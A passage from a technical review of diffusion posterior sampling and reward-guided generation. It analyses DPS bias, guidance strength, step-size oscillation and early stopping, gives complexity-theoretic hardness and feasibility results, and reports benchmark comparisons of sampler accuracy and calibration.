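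DPS treats the measurement as less noisy than it is. In the worked example, where J_t = e^(−t) and K = 1/2, the apparent precision at β = 1 is 2 instead of 1, which predicts a mean of 0.667a and a variance of 0.333. Stochastic DPS actually ends with a mean of 0.632a and a variance of 0.432, so this simplified reading overstates the loss of variance. At β = 1/4, it predicts a variance of 0.048, less than half the actual DPS value of 0.125. The error arises because the simplified reading freezes the path at x, whereas noising moves the state away from x and makes the denoised mean depend less and less on where the path began.

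At β = 1, the DPS output is the correct answer for a measurement of 1.11a with noise variance 0.76. DPS behaves as if the instrument were more precise and had given a more extreme reading. The simplified description accounts only for the greater precision, so it would be incomplete even with the right precision.

### What solvable cases leave open about learned rewards

Most of these results use a reward that curves downwards everywhere, as the log likelihood of a linear measurement does. A neural network trained on human preferences may curve upwards in some directions and downwards in others, and where it curves upwards, scoring the denoised mean can understate the effect of the reward instead of exaggerating it. If we replace the reward in the worked example with r(x) = +x²/2 and take β = 2, the exact term equals the DPS term divided by 1 − v/β, so DPS pushes too weakly. The target variance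 is 2, but stochastic DPS gives 1.72 and deterministic DPS gives 1.65.

Gaussian examples with quadratic rewards also leave out one of the two approximations in DPS, because the curvature term has no gradient in these examples. A learned reward may give a blurry denoised mean an almost arbitrary score, and the Gaussian formulas don't give the size or direction of that error.

Dandapanthula and Boffi acknowledge that their closed-form results cover only Gaussian and Gaussian-mixture distributions with quadratic rewards. They also tried a reward with two peaks, for which no closed form exists, and one-sample guidance again concentrated samples too heavily near the peaks. This reward is somewhat more complicated, but still a smooth function of two variables.

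The solved examples are most informative about reward hacking, in which a sampler reaches high scores but produces less realistic output. This kind of failure can occur without a flawed reward, although people often blame it on flaws in the reward network. The reward in these examples is simple and correct by construction, yet deterministic DPS still overshoots and loses nearly all its variety at β = 1/4. Only experiments on real models can show how much of the reward hacking seen with learned rewards comes from the guidance approximation and how much from the reward networks.

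## Analysis of guidance strength, step size and early stopping

The calculations so far assume that a sampler follows its guidance formula exactly. Most implementations multiply the guidance term by a tuned strength, set the step size by a separate rule, and often switch guidance off before the last steps. These choices change the output distribution even when the guidance term has no error.

### Multiplying a correct guidance term

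Dhariwal and Nichol used classifier guidance strengths of up to s = 10. Many people assume that, with an ideal classifier, a strength above 1 samples from the distribution proportional to p(x)p(y | x)^s. The exact term for that target, followed by the term that the sampler uses, is

∇ log E[p(y | x_0)^s | x_t],

∇ log (E[p(y | x_0) | x_t])^s.

The sampler takes the power after averaging instead of before, which, as we saw earlier, generally gives a different gradient.

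*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) derives where guided samples end up for a deterministic sampler and two equally common classes. In its clearest example the classes do not overlap, so p(y | x) is 1 inside the chosen class and 0 outside it. Raising it to the power s changes nothing, so the target is the whole class in its usual proportions at every s. Yet as s grows, the samples gather at the edge of the class farthest from the other class. A model of cats and dogs guided strongly toward dogs would produce the least cat-like dogs.

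They prove this for classes that occupy two separate intervals on a line. The sample lands near the end of its interval farthest from the other class, at a distance of order 1/√(log s), with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast in the guidance strength s. At high noise, a state could still come from either class, so the classifier has a gradient, and multiplying it by s pushes the state past the far end of the interval. Late in sampling, the score pulls the state back, and it stops at the first part of the interval it reaches, which is that far end.

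Their second theorem covers an equal mixture of N(1, 1) and N(−1, 1), guided toward the first component. As the guidance strength s grows, the samples move outward in proportion to √s, but the target moves outward only about as fast as log s. Solving their equation numerically at s = 10 gives a median of 3.56 for the guided samples, compared with 1.78 for the target. Only about 1.4% of the target lies above 3.56.

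A third theorem shows that, however small the average error in the score, a large enough s can leave samples outside the range of the data, because the overshoot carries them into regions where the model has learned little. The constants in the proof are far from practical. The proof places such a sample at ln(s − 1)/32, which must exceed 2, so s must be above 10²⁷. The trajectories travel much farther than that, so the same argument with a different cutoff appears to need an s of only a few hundred.

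Chidambaram and colleagues saw the overshoot and return in a model of handwritten digits. They did not see it on ImageNet with Dhariwal and Nichol's models, even at s = 25, probably because ImageNet classes are not well separated. The largest strength they tried on ImageNet that kept all pixel values within the valid range was s = 5. The detailed description of samples at an edge may therefore not apply to photographs, but the mismatch between the two gradients above does not depend on the shape of the classes.

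### The step size in DPS

The guidance part of a DPS step is −ζ_t ∇‖y − A(x̂_0)‖², and following the approximate score requires ζ_t = v_t/(2s²), where s is again the measurement noise and v_t the variance of the unguided step. The published algorithm instead uses

ζ_t = κ / ‖y − A(x̂_0)‖,

where κ is a constant that users tune. Porteous and colleagues give its usual range as 0.2 to 1, and *Think Twice Before You Act* (2024) describes the same rule. Dividing by the residual, ‖y − A(x̂_0)‖, changes the reward. The gradient of a squared length is twice the length times the gradient of the length, so the length cancels and the guidance move becomes

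−2κ ∇‖y − A(x̂_0)‖.

This is the move for a reward based on the unsquared residual. The move also lacks the factor v_t, which every term of a properly discretised equation should contain. Matching it to the general rule, v_t∇r/β, gives

r(x)/β = −(2κ/v_t) ‖y − A(x)‖.

In the standard 1,000-step schedule, v_t falls from about 0.02 at the start of generation to about 0.0001 at the end, so the weight on the residual rises from about 100κ to 18,000κ. Porteous and colleagues conclude that DPS as implemented targets a distribution proportional to p(x) exp(−18,000κ‖y − A(x)‖). It samples this distribution only approximately, because it still evaluates the residual at the denoised mean. Doubling the number of steps halves each v_t and doubles the weight, so a user who adds steps for accuracy also changes the target distribution.

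Whether 18,000 is excessive depends on the measurement. If the measurement is a single number with noise s = 0.05, the correct log likelihood changes by about 20 per unit of residual at a typical residual, so 18,000 amounts to an absolute constraint. For a noisy copy of a 256 × 256 colour image with the same s, the noise alone gives a residual of about 22 and the correct rate is about 8,900, so a κ near 0.5 is about right at the end of sampling. The same κ therefore corresponds to very different measurement noise in different problems, and the formula for ζ_t does not contain s.

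Omitting the factor may even help at high noise, because the DPS term in the Gaussian example was most excessive in those early steps, and this rule gives them a relatively small weight.

### Oscillation near the constraint

Minimizing |x| by moves of fixed length δ illustrates why DPS oscillates near y = A(x). Once x is closer to zero than δ, each move overshoots zero, and x alternates between positive and negative forever. In an ordinary numerical method, δ shrinks with the step size, so smaller steps make the oscillation negligible. The DPS move does not shrink, because the missing v_t cancels the effect of a finer schedule. Porteous and colleagues conclude that no choice of step size removes the oscillation. It stays bounded with the unsquared residual, but grows with a squared residual if the step is too large.

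They demonstrate this with a Gaussian base distribution in the plane, centred at (1, 1) with standard deviation 0.22 in each direction. The measurement fixes the second coordinate at 1.5, and each guidance move is about 0.35 long near the end. The second coordinate jumped across 1.5 at every step, and three sample trajectories ended at 1.73, 1.36 and 1.67. Over 10,000 trajectories, the samples filled a band extending 0.35 on either side of 1.5, wider than the spread of the base distribution. When they evaluated the guidance gradient at the end of each step instead of the beginning, with the same random noise, every sample landed on 1.5. The oscillation therefore comes from the numerical method and would occur even with exact scores.

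Their other demonstration uses MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They trained a simple classifier and rewarded the diffusion model for images on which the classifier's output was close to 1 for a chosen digit, such as 3, and close to 0 for the other nine. With a constant step size of 0.1, the distance between the outputs and these targets oscillated throughout sampling. The directions of successive changes to the image were nearly unrelated at intermediate noise, but near the end each change almost reversed the previous one. The classifier was still very confident that the finished image showed the right digit, so a test of accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

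By the same stability calculation, oscillation begins when the residual falls below roughly κ times the square of the measurement's largest response to a unit change in the image. For a measurement that copies pixels, that threshold is κ, which is at most 1 in the usual range. A realistic image cannot reproduce the noise in the colour example above, so the residual there should stay near 22 and oscillation should not start. The analysis is most relevant to nearly noiseless measurements and to rewards with few outputs, such as the digit classifier. *Online Posterior Sampling with a Diffusion Prior* (Kveton, Oreshkin and colleagues, 2024) also describes methods such as DPS as unstable when the gradient of the log likelihood is large.

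A single step size may also be inadequate. *Solving Linear Inverse Problems Provably via Posterior Sampling with Latent Diffusion Models* (2023) proves that DPS can recover a signal exactly from noiseless linear measurements, but the proof requires a different step size in each direction. Each step size must be inversely proportional to the square of the measurement's response in that direction, and with other values the algorithm fails to converge to the true signal.

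### Stopping guidance early

Users often avoid the oscillation by switching guidance off at some noise level t* and finishing with ordinary denoising. In the digit experiment, switching guidance off for the last 100 steps removed the oscillation from those steps, but the classifier's outputs also stopped moving toward their intended values.

Stopping has its own effect on the distribution. Let q(x_t*) be the density of noisy states when guidance stops, and let g = q/p_t* be its ratio to the unguided density. Ordinary denoising turns each state into a draw from its denoising posterior, so by Bayes' rule the density of finished samples is

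∫ q(x_t*) p(x | x_t*) dx_t* = p(x) E[g(x_t*) | x_0 = x].

The output is the base distribution reweighted by an average of g over noised versions of x. For DPS, Porteous and colleagues write g as the exponentiated reward at the denoised mean, with the guidance weight used at t*, times the bias that has built up by then. Because of this averaging, two images that become almost indistinguishable at noise level t* receive almost the same weight, even if one has a much higher reward.

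Even exact guidance fails to sample from the target distribution if it stops early. In the worked Gaussian example with β = 1/4, applying the exact guidance term until a_t² reaches 0.9 and then stopping gives samples with mean 0.72a and variance 0.35, whereas the target has mean 0.8a and variance 0.2.

Early stopping can partly offset guidance that is too strong. Huang and colleagues prove that a suitable stopping time gives greedy flow-map guidance the same variance as the optimal solution of their control problem. They also show an example in which stopping 30% of the way through generation gives a variance close to that of the reward-tilted distribution, but a mean that is too low. The base distribution in that example has mean 0, and the reward peaks at 1.5. Their formulas give a mean of 0.41 for the reward-tilted distribution and 0.22 for the early-stopped samples. In this Gaussian case,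 stopping early has exactly the same effect as guiding all the way with a smaller strength.

### Guidance strength and temperature

A defender of approximate guidance could reply that this hardly matters, because users tune the guidance strength and can turn it down if it is too large. To test this in the Gaussian example, we set β = 1/4 and adjust DPS until either the mean or the variance matches the target. The table shows the results.

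| Adjustment to DPS | Variance when the mean is correct (target 0.2) | Mean when the variance is correct (target 0.8a) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower constant strength, stochastic sampler | 0.30 | 0.92a |
| Lower constant strength, deterministic sampler | 0.31 | 0.97a |
| Early stopping, stochastic sampler | 0.72 | 0.98a |
| Early stopping, deterministic sampler | 0.83 | 1.53a |

Tuning the guidance strength helps. With a = 3, unadjusted stochastic DPS has a mean that is too high by 0.55, more than the target's standard deviation. A lower strength can remove that error but leaves the variance 50% too large. At β = 1, the same adjustment leaves a variance of 0.54 against a target of 0.5, which would be good enough for most purposes. Early stopping does worse than a lower strength because it keeps the early steps, where the DPS term is least accurate, and discards the late ones, where it is nearly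 correct.

No constant strength gives both the correct mean and the correct variance, as Dandapanthula and Boffi also conclude from their formulas. If we replace 1/β in the DPS term with a tuned strength k, the stochastic sampler's final samples have mean a(1 − e^(−k)) and variance e^(−k) sinh(k)/k. A reward-tilted distribution with that mean has variance e^(−k), which is smaller because sinh(k)/k is greater than 1 for every positive k. The DPS samples therefore do not follow the reward-tilted distribution at any temperature.

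The guidance strength that comes closest to the tilted distribution also depends on which of its properties we want to match. For greedy flow-map guidance, the formulas of Huang and colleagues show that matching the variance of the tilt at temperature β takes a strength of ln(1 + 2c/β)/(2π√c), where c is the variance of the base distribution. Matching the mean takes exactly twice that strength. Both strengths grow only logarithmically as β falls, and both depend on c, which differs between directions in any realistic model. Huang and colleagues therefore warn that guidance strength needs a different scaling from the temperature of a reward tilt.

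A tuned strength in a published experiment therefore does not identify a β. In an inverse problem, the measurement noise still determines the correct target, whatever step size the user chose. An aesthetic reward comes with nothing that determines the target, so a claim about how close a sampler is to it is incomplete without a stated temperature. The choice of temperature can change whether the samples seem to vary too little or too much. At β = 1/4, unadjusted stochastic DPS has a variance of 0.125, which is too small compared with the target's 0.2. But the reward-tilted distribution with the same mean as those samples has a variance of only 0.018, and compared with that distribution, the samples' variance is almost seven times too large.

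## Proofs of when exact sampling is and is not feasible

No tuning makes DPS sample from the reward-tilted distribution, even for a Gaussian, but some other algorithm might do so for every base distribution and reward. Several proofs address whether an algorithm given the exact base score at every noise level can sample close to the target in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the dimension d.

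With accurate scores, an unguided sampler runs in polynomial time for almost any base distribution. If an algorithm could also compute the exact guidance term efficiently, it could add that term to the base score to get the score of the noised target, and the same sampler would produce the target. Computing the exact guidance term is therefore infeasible whenever sampling the target is infeasible.

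### Hiding a secret in the base distribution

*Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) starts from a one-way function f, which is easy to compute but which no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably invert. Modern cryptography depends on such functions. Suppose a diffusion model's samples are pairs of a random string u and its output f(u). Generating these pairs is easy, because one can pick u and then compute f(u). But if we measure only f(u), a sampler for the conditional distribution would have to fill in u, which means inverting f.

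The score must also be easy to compute for the example to prove anything about guidance. Writing every bit as +1 or −1 might make the score hard to compute, because at medium noise a noisy state could come from a huge number of pairs (u, f(u)), and there is no obvious way to average over them. Gupta and colleagues therefore encode u and f(u) at different scales. Each bit of u puts one coordinate near a large value R or near −R. Each bit of f(u) puts a Gaussian coordinate on one of two fine grids, offset by half their spacing. A little noise blurs both grids into the same smooth Gaussian, so f(u) can no longer be read from the noisy state, but u still can. When the noise is low enough to distinguish the grids, a network can read off u, compute f(u) and obtain the score from it.

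If one-way functions exist, some linear inverse problems have posteriors that no polynomial-time algorithm can sample from, although unguided sampling from the same model is fast. This holds even if the sampler only has to land within distance 0.1 of a correct draw nine times out of ten. It also holds without an extreme temperature, since the measurement noise shrinks only as 1/log²d.

Rejection sampling always works, but its running time is exponential in the number of measurements. It draws unguided samples and accepts each with probability exp(−‖y − Ax‖²/(2s²)), where s is the measurement noise. Gupta and colleagues show that no general method can be much faster if some one-way functions take exponential time to invert. The same bound applies to particle methods, which would need exponentially many particles in the worst case.

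Natural images are very different from this construction, and Gupta and colleagues concede that the distribution in their proof is not very "nice" and that approximate samplers seem to do a decent job in practice. Their theorem rules out a method that works for every model. It does not estimate the bias on natural images, and any proof that a method works on them will have to use their properties.

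### Ising models and the PARTITION problem

Bruna and Han (2024), in *Posterior Sampling with Denoising Oracles via Tilted Transport*, reach a similar conclusion with a much simpler base distribution, the uniform distribution over d-dimensional vectors whose coordinates are each +1 or −1. Because the coordinates are independent, the i-th coordinate of the denoised mean is tanh(a_t x_{t,i}/σ_t²). With the reward r(x)/β = −½xᵀQx, the target is an Ising model, which describes interacting magnetic spins.

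Earlier work had shown that sampling Ising models can be infeasible. Once the gap between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of Q exceeds 2, a fast general sampler would yield fast randomized algorithms for NP-hard problems. Weaker evidence suggests that the threshold is 1, and the guarantees for the best general algorithms also stop there. Only the gap matters, because ‖x‖² equals d at every corner of the cube, so adding a multiple of the identity to Q does not change the distribution. In an inverse problem, the eigenvalues are the precisions of the measurement in different directions, so these examples are hard because the measurement is much more precise in some directions than in others. Bruna and Han also prove that sampling remains hard when narrow Gaussians replace the corners, so the hardness does not come from the discreteness of the cube.

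Even one measured direction can be enough, as Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, show with the PARTITION problem. This NP-hard problem asks whether a list of integers b_1, …, b_d splits into two groups with equal sums. Equivalently, is there a choice of signs x_i = ±1 for which b·x = 0? They keep the cube as the base distribution and set

r(x)/β = −(d + 5)(b·x)².

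A corner that solves the problem has reward 0 and weight exp(r/β) = 1. At any other corner, b·x is a nonzero integer, so the weight is at most e^(−d−5). There are at most 2^d such corners, so their combined weight is below 0.007. If a solution exists, the target therefore puts more than 99% of its probability on solutions. Someone with a fast sampler could draw one sample, round each coordinate to its sign and check the sum. The check would almost always succeed when a solution exists and would never succeed otherwise, so the sampler would solve PARTITION.

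This proof needs enormous rewards because PARTITION is hard only when the integers have very many digits. A standard table-filling algorithm handles smaller ones. Moitra and colleagues note that their theorem does not exclude an algorithm whose time grows polynomially with the size of the reward, though they doubt that one exists. The reward is equivalent to measuring a single number with exponentially small relative error. With one measurement and moderate noise, the bound of Gupta and colleagues implies that rejection sampling is feasible for most readings that the base distribution would produce. The PARTITION result is therefore weaker evidence about practical guidance than the cryptographic and Ising results, which do not need such extreme rewards.

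### Do the complexity assumptions still stand?

The existence of one-way functions implies that NP-hard problems have no fast randomized algorithms. This implies that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve. All three statements remain unproved, though most researchers believe P ≠ NP. The question was still open in late November, when Maier (2026) wrote about a public attempt by AI agents in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*.

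On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes as a long-recognised "warmup" to it. The result fits the expectation that P ≠ NP but does not imply it. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports speculation about unpublished results, which is not evidence either way.

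The cryptographic assumption is the strongest of the three, so it is the most likely to be false. The *Math* page of the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI lists an announcement by Anthropic, from around December 1, that unreleased Claude models had found theoretical flaws in post-quantum cryptography. A flaw in one scheme removes one candidate for f, but the theorem holds as long as some one-way function exists. A proof that P = NP would void every hardness result in this section.

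### The exact formula for linear rewards

For a linear reward, r(x) = wᵀx, exact sampling is feasible for any base distribution of bounded extent. Moitra and colleagues prove this with a short calculation. Up to a constant factor, the density of the noised target is

π_t(x_t) ∝ ∫ p(x_0) exp(wᵀx_0/β − ‖x_t − a_t x_0‖²/(2σ_t²)) dx_0.

Both terms in the exponent depend on x_0 in ways that combine. Define the shifted point

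x_t′ = x_t + (σ_t²/a_t) w/β.

Completing the square turns the exponent into

wᵀx_t/(a_t β) − ‖x_t′ − a_t x_0‖²/(2σ_t²) + constant.

The first term does not involve x_0 and comes out of the integral. What remains inside is the integral for the noised base density at x_t′, so π_t(x_t) is proportional to exp(wᵀx_t/(a_t β)) p_t(x_t′). Taking the gradient of the logarithm gives

∇ log π_t(x_t) = w/(a_t β) + ∇ log p_t(x_t′).

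The score of the noised target at x_t is the base score at a shifted point x_t′, plus a vector that is constant at each noise level. By Tweedie's formula, the target's denoised mean at x_t is the base model's denoised mean at x_t′. In the cat and dog example with a linear reward, this gives tanh(1/(2β)) at the halfway state, the exact shift found earlier.

For a linear reward, moving from x_t to x_t′ changes the base model's denoised mean, to first order, by C_t w/β, which is the DPS shift. DPS thus differentiates the denoiser to approximate a value that one evaluation at x_t′ would give exactly. The theorem's time bound does not depend on the temperature, so sampling is feasible even under a very strong linear tilt.

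McDonald (2026), in *Technical Note on Relating Scores of Tilted Distributions*, extends the formula to rewards that also contain −c‖x‖²/2, which penalizes every direction equally. The target's denoised mean is then the base model's denoised mean at a different point and a lower noise level. This covers an inverse problem in which we observe the whole image with equal noise in every pixel. Bruna and Han explain that this case is easy because the measurement, suitably scaled, is itself a noisy state, so ordinary stochastic denoising from it produces a draw from p(x | y). Exact sampling can therefore be easier with a quadratic penalty in every direction than with a penalty in only one.

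### Building convex rewards out of linear ones

Linear tilts also give access to some curved rewards. Suppose r(x)/β = ½‖Lx‖², where L has k rows, so that the reward rises quadratically in k directions. Moitra and colleagues use an identity from physics, the Hubbard–Stratonovich transform:

exp(½‖Lx‖²) = average of exp(zᵀLx) over standard Gaussian z.

The target is therefore a mixture of linear tilts, one for each z. The algorithm lays a grid over the k-dimensional space of z and estimates the weight of each grid point. It then picks a point according to the weights and samples the corresponding linear tilt. To estimate a weight, it strengthens the tilt in small steps and measures the change at each step using samples from the previous step, because a direct estimate from unguided samples could take exponentially long.

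The running time is polynomial in d but exponential in k. Alternating between sampling x given z and z given x looks faster but can get stuck. When there are two distant modes, a positive z makes x likely to land in the positive mode, which in turn keeps z positive. With many directions, sampling becomes infeasible for positive quadratics too. The proof is a reduction from MAX-CUT, an NP-hard graph problem, and does not need exponentially large rewards.

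*The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, May 2026) extends the method to any convex reward that depends on only k linear features of x and has a bounded slope. A convex function lies above all its tangent planes. The algorithm takes tangent planes at m points and combines their exponentials into an upper envelope for exp(r/β), which is again a mixture of linear tilts. It then draws from this mixture and corrects the excess by rejection, accepting on average at least one in every e·m proposals, where e ≈ 2.7.

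The number of planes m is at most (1 + 4ℓR)^k, where ℓ is the steepest slope of r/β and R is the radius of the region that the features occupy. If ℓR is 10, the bound is 1,681 planes for two features (k = 2) and about 10¹⁶ for ten (k = 10). The construction cannot produce a negative quadratic, because the logarithm of a mixture of linear exponentials is always convex. A neural network trained on human preferences is unlikely to be convex or to depend on only a few linear features, so these results do not cover typical learned rewards.

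### Changing the measure of closeness

The reward-tilted distribution is the best tradeoff between reward and closeness to the base model when KL divergence measures closeness. Moitra and colleagues also consider the squared Wasserstein distance, which measures how far samples move. One can then sample from the best distribution by drawing y from the base model and replacing it with the x that maximises r(x) − λ‖x − y‖², where λ sets the strength of the penalty on movement.

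This partly reverses the earlier pattern. Finding x is feasible for a concave reward, such as a negative quadratic, because it is a standard convex optimisation problem, even though the KL version can encode the NP-hard problem PARTITION. Rewards that depend on few features are feasible whether or not they are convex, because the algorithm can search the feature space. But convex quadratics in many directions can be hard, again by a reduction from MAX-CUT.

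The reward-tilted and Wasserstein targets can differ a great deal. In one of the paper's examples, the base distribution has equal modes at −2 and 2, each with standard deviation 0.7, and the reward is −0.15(x − 2)². With β = 1, the reward-tilted distribution puts 89% of its samples in the mode at 2. The Wasserstein version with λ = 0.15 leaves half the samples in each mode but moves the lower mode from −2 to 0, where the base model produces very few samples. For an image generator, this would mean editing finished images without any check that the results still look like images. The Wasserstein problem is easier, but it is a poor substitute for reward tilting when the purpose of staying close to p is realism.

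### Structure that makes inverse problems feasible

Negative quadratics arise in every linear inverse problem with Gaussian noise, so the positive results for these problems need assumptions about the base distribution, the measurement or both. Bruna and Han generalise the trick that works when every pixel has equal noise. Their tilted transport method converts an inverse problem exactly into another one at a higher noise level, where the base distribution is smoother and the measurement is more informative. Another sampler solves the new problem, and ordinary denoising without guidance then turns its answer into a clean sample.

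The new problem is easy if its target is strongly log-concave, which means that the log density curves downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. Let v be the noise variance of the most precisely measured direction, and let κ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest precision. Bruna and Han prove that the condition holds if the largest variance of the denoising posterior in any direction, over all states at noise variance v, is less than

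v κ/(κ − 1).

The restriction disappears when the measurement is equally precise in all directions (κ = 1). If the measurement misses some directions entirely, as in inpainting, the limit is v. Two possible images a distance 2h apart then violate the condition when h² exceeds v, because the posterior halfway between them has variance h². The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a violation does not prove that the problem is hard. However, the guarantee does not cover precise measurements that leave distinct modes possible.

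The newest positive result allows many modes. *Diffusion Models are Provably Efficient Priors for Sparse Recovery* (Lee, Xu and Chi, 2026) studies signals in which each coordinate is zero with high probability and standard Gaussian otherwise. Its sampler evaluates the likelihood at the noisy state itself and increases the assumed measurement noise when the diffusion noise is high. Unlike DPS, this sampler follows the sequence of densities that its approximate tilts define. It uses Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly moves samples along a density's score and adds noise. It changes the density slowly enough that the distribution of the samples stays close to it.

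Lee and colleagues prove that this method reaches the correct posterior in polynomial time, with a nearly minimal number of measurements. Their guarantee also allows for errors in the score, which most of the other positive results exclude. Each measurement must mix many coordinates, so the guarantee does not cover measurements that copy some coordinates and omit the rest. The bound on the number of steps grows as the sixth power of the dimension, and that factor alone is 10¹⁸ for 1,000 dimensions. The theorem therefore shows that sampling is feasible in principle, though the method may need far fewer steps than the bound.

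### Evaluating a learned denoiser at the shifted point

Assuming exact scores makes the hardness proofs stronger, since a learned score can only give the sampler less information. The same assumption is a serious weakness for the linear-tilt formula, because a network learns the denoised mean from noised training examples, and x_t′ may lie far from all of them. In the cat and dog example with β = 0.1 and a_t = 0.5, the shift is 7.5, while noisy states have a standard deviation of 1. The exact denoiser is still correct at that distance, but a network would not have been trained on such inputs.

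McDonald and Bartlett (2026), in *Internal Guidance as a Sampling Method for Tilted Diffusion Models*, address this problem for data on the corners of a cube. They call their approach internal guidance because it changes the denoiser's input rather than adding to its output. For a reward that takes the values +1 and −1, they append the reward to each training example as an extra coordinate, which makes the reward a linear function of the extended example. This does not contradict the hardness proofs, because the network must be trained to denoise examples and rewards jointly, which provides information that the score of p alone does not.

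A typical noisy state has coordinates of similar size, but the shift makes the reward coordinate much larger than the others. McDonald and Bartlett use the fact that the cube's corners all have the same length as vectors to find other inputs with the same correct output. They also rescale the coordinates at random during training, so that the training data include examples with a large reward coordinate. One network then works for many tilts without further training. However, an existing image generator would not have been trained this way, and the constant-length argument does not apply to ordinary continuous images.

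The tests compare the samples with known targets. 4×4 Sudoku has 288 valid grids, and the target distribution makes them equally likely. In 3,000 valid samples, the exact denoiser produced all 288 grids and passed a uniformity test. The trained network produced 287 but failed the test, with some grids appearing too often.

On larger problems, accuracy depended on whether the network reused its prediction from the previous step or computed a fresh one at each step. Reusing the previous prediction gave valid 9×9 grids 87% of the time, against a target of 95%, but at one moderate tilt it generated a requested handwritten digit 57.8% of the time, when the target was 45.9%. Computing a fresh prediction matched the target digit rates at weak and moderate tilts, but the share of valid 9×9 grids levelled off near 60%.

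## Simulations in which the correct distribution is known

McDonald and Bartlett could check their sampler because a computer can list all 288 valid 4×4 Sudoku grids. Photographs can't be listed this way, so tests on image generators tend to measure image quality and average reward rather than the distance from the reward-tilted distribution. Experimenters can measure that distance in a simulation. They choose a base distribution and a reward for which another method samples the target accurately, run guidance on the same problem, and compare the two sets of samples.

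The reference must not share the errors of the sampler under test. When Dandapanthula and Boffi tried a reward with two peaks, they computed the reference with the same kind of guidance they were testing, using 1,000 guesses per step instead of one. Any bias that remains with 1,000 guesses would also appear in that reference. The tests below mostly use references that do not depend on guidance.

### Signals built from random jumps

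The most thorough simulation is in *A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms*, where Zach, Haouchat and Unser recover signals from noisy linear measurements. Each signal has 64 values, and each value equals the previous one plus an independent random jump. The jumps follow one of six distributions. Extreme jumps are rare under the Gaussian and Laplace distributions. They are more common under the three Student-t distributions, increasingly so as the degrees of freedom fall from 3 to 2 to 1. The Student-t distribution with 1 degree of freedom is the Cauchy distribution, which has no mean. Under the sixth, the spike-and-slab distribution, a jump can be exactly zero.

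The four inverse problems are removing noise, undoing a blur, filling in missing values when each value has a 40% chance of being measured, and reconstructing a signal from some of its frequencies, as medical scanners do. The noise typically has about 6% of the amplitude of the measured signal, so the tilt is strong.

The reference comes from Gibbs sampling, which draws from a complicated distribution by updating one group of variables at a time. A Student-t jump, for example, behaves like a Gaussian jump with a random variance. The posterior over signals is Gaussian and easy to draw from once the variances are fixed, and each variance follows a simple one-dimensional distribution given the signal. Alternating between drawing the signal and drawing the variances converges to the correct posterior, with no step size to tune. For every measurement, Zach and colleagues discard the first 100,000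 rounds and keep the next 200,000.

Gibbs sampling also provides an ideal denoiser. At each of 1,000 denoising steps, a short Gibbs run draws 300 clean signals from the denoising posterior. Their average is the denoised mean and their covariance is C_t, so DPS needs neither a network nor a backward pass. Without guidance, a sampler using this denoiser reproduced the distribution of jumps almost perfectly, so any errors that appear with guidance must come from the guidance rule or its settings.

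The benchmark compares DPS with two other methods. DiffPIR replaces the denoised mean with a compromise between it and the measurement, then adds noise again. DPnP alternates between drawing a complete sample from the denoising posterior and drawing from a Gaussian that combines this sample with the measurement. Unlike DPS, DPnP becomes exact as the number of iterations goes to infinity.

### Good averages

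One of the two measures is the error of the averaged samples. The mean of the true posterior has the smallest expected squared error of any estimate, so Zach and colleagues average 50 samples from each method and compare the squared error of that average with that of the Gibbs mean. They express the ratio of the two errors in decibels, so 0 means equal errors, 3 means twice the error and 10 means ten times the error. The table gives the range of the average decibel values across the four inverse problems when the methods use a denoising network trained on a million signals.

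| Jumps | DPS | DiffPIR | DPnP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.12–0.15 | 0.07–0.16 | 0.10–0.24 |
| Laplace | 0.12–0.26 | 0.07–0.09 | 0.11–0.20 |
| Student-t, 3 degrees | 0.10–0.35 | 0.08–0.15 | 0.10–0.27 |
| Student-t, 2 degrees | 0.28–0.53 | 0.07–0.11 | 0.10–0.39 |
| Spike-and-slab | 2.2–5.9 | 0.2–1.1 | 0.5–1.9 |
| Cauchy | 3.3–23.3 | 0.9–10.5 | 1.2–10.9 |

A perfect sampler would score about 0.09 decibels rather than 0, because the random error in the average of 50 correct samples adds one fiftieth to the expected squared error. DPS therefore has nearly the best average possible for Gaussian jumps. DiffPIR sometimes scores 0.07, slightly better than a perfect sampler would, probably because samples with too little spread have an average that varies less.

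With spike-and-slab jumps, the error of DPS is between 1.7 and 3.9 times the minimum. With Cauchy jumps, its error in filling in missing values is about 215 times the minimum, a gap of 23.3 decibels. On the same problem, a classical smoothing method that penalises the squared size of the jumps had a gap of only 0.42 decibels.

### Wrong spread

A sampler can have the right average and still misrepresent the uncertainty. To test for this, Zach and colleagues rank the 50 samples for a measurement from highest to lowest true posterior density and note the density of the 45th. All signals with a higher density than this form a credible region, which should contain the original signal in 90% of trials. A lower percentage means that the samples cluster too closely around the most probable signals, and a higher one means that they include too many improbable signals. This table gives the percentages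 with the ideal denoiser, again as a range over the four problems.

| Jumps | Gibbs reference | DPS | DiffPIR | DPnP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 89–91 | 0 | 0 | 12–67 |
| Laplace | 90–91 | 0 | 0 | 6–11 |
| Student-t, 3 degrees | 89–91 | 0 | 0 | 6–13 |
| Student-t, 2 degrees | 91–92 | 0–15 | 0–1 | 6–13 |
| Spike-and-slab | 86–91 | 100 | 100 | 31–41 |
| Cauchy | 89–91 | 74–100 | 2–92 | 6–8 |

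None of the three methods is calibrated, and DPS fails completely on the Gaussian signals for which its average was almost perfect.

Coverage is a severe test in 64 dimensions, so zero coverage doesn't necessarily mean that the sampler has collapsed completely. Suppose the true posterior is Gaussian, and a sampler has the right mean but only 80% of the right variance in every direction. Its coverage drops from 90% to about 49%. With half the right variance, coverage drops below 1%, whereas in one dimension it would still be 76%. In the worked Gaussian example, stochastic DPS has about half the target's variance under a strong tilt, which is enough to explain coverage near zero.

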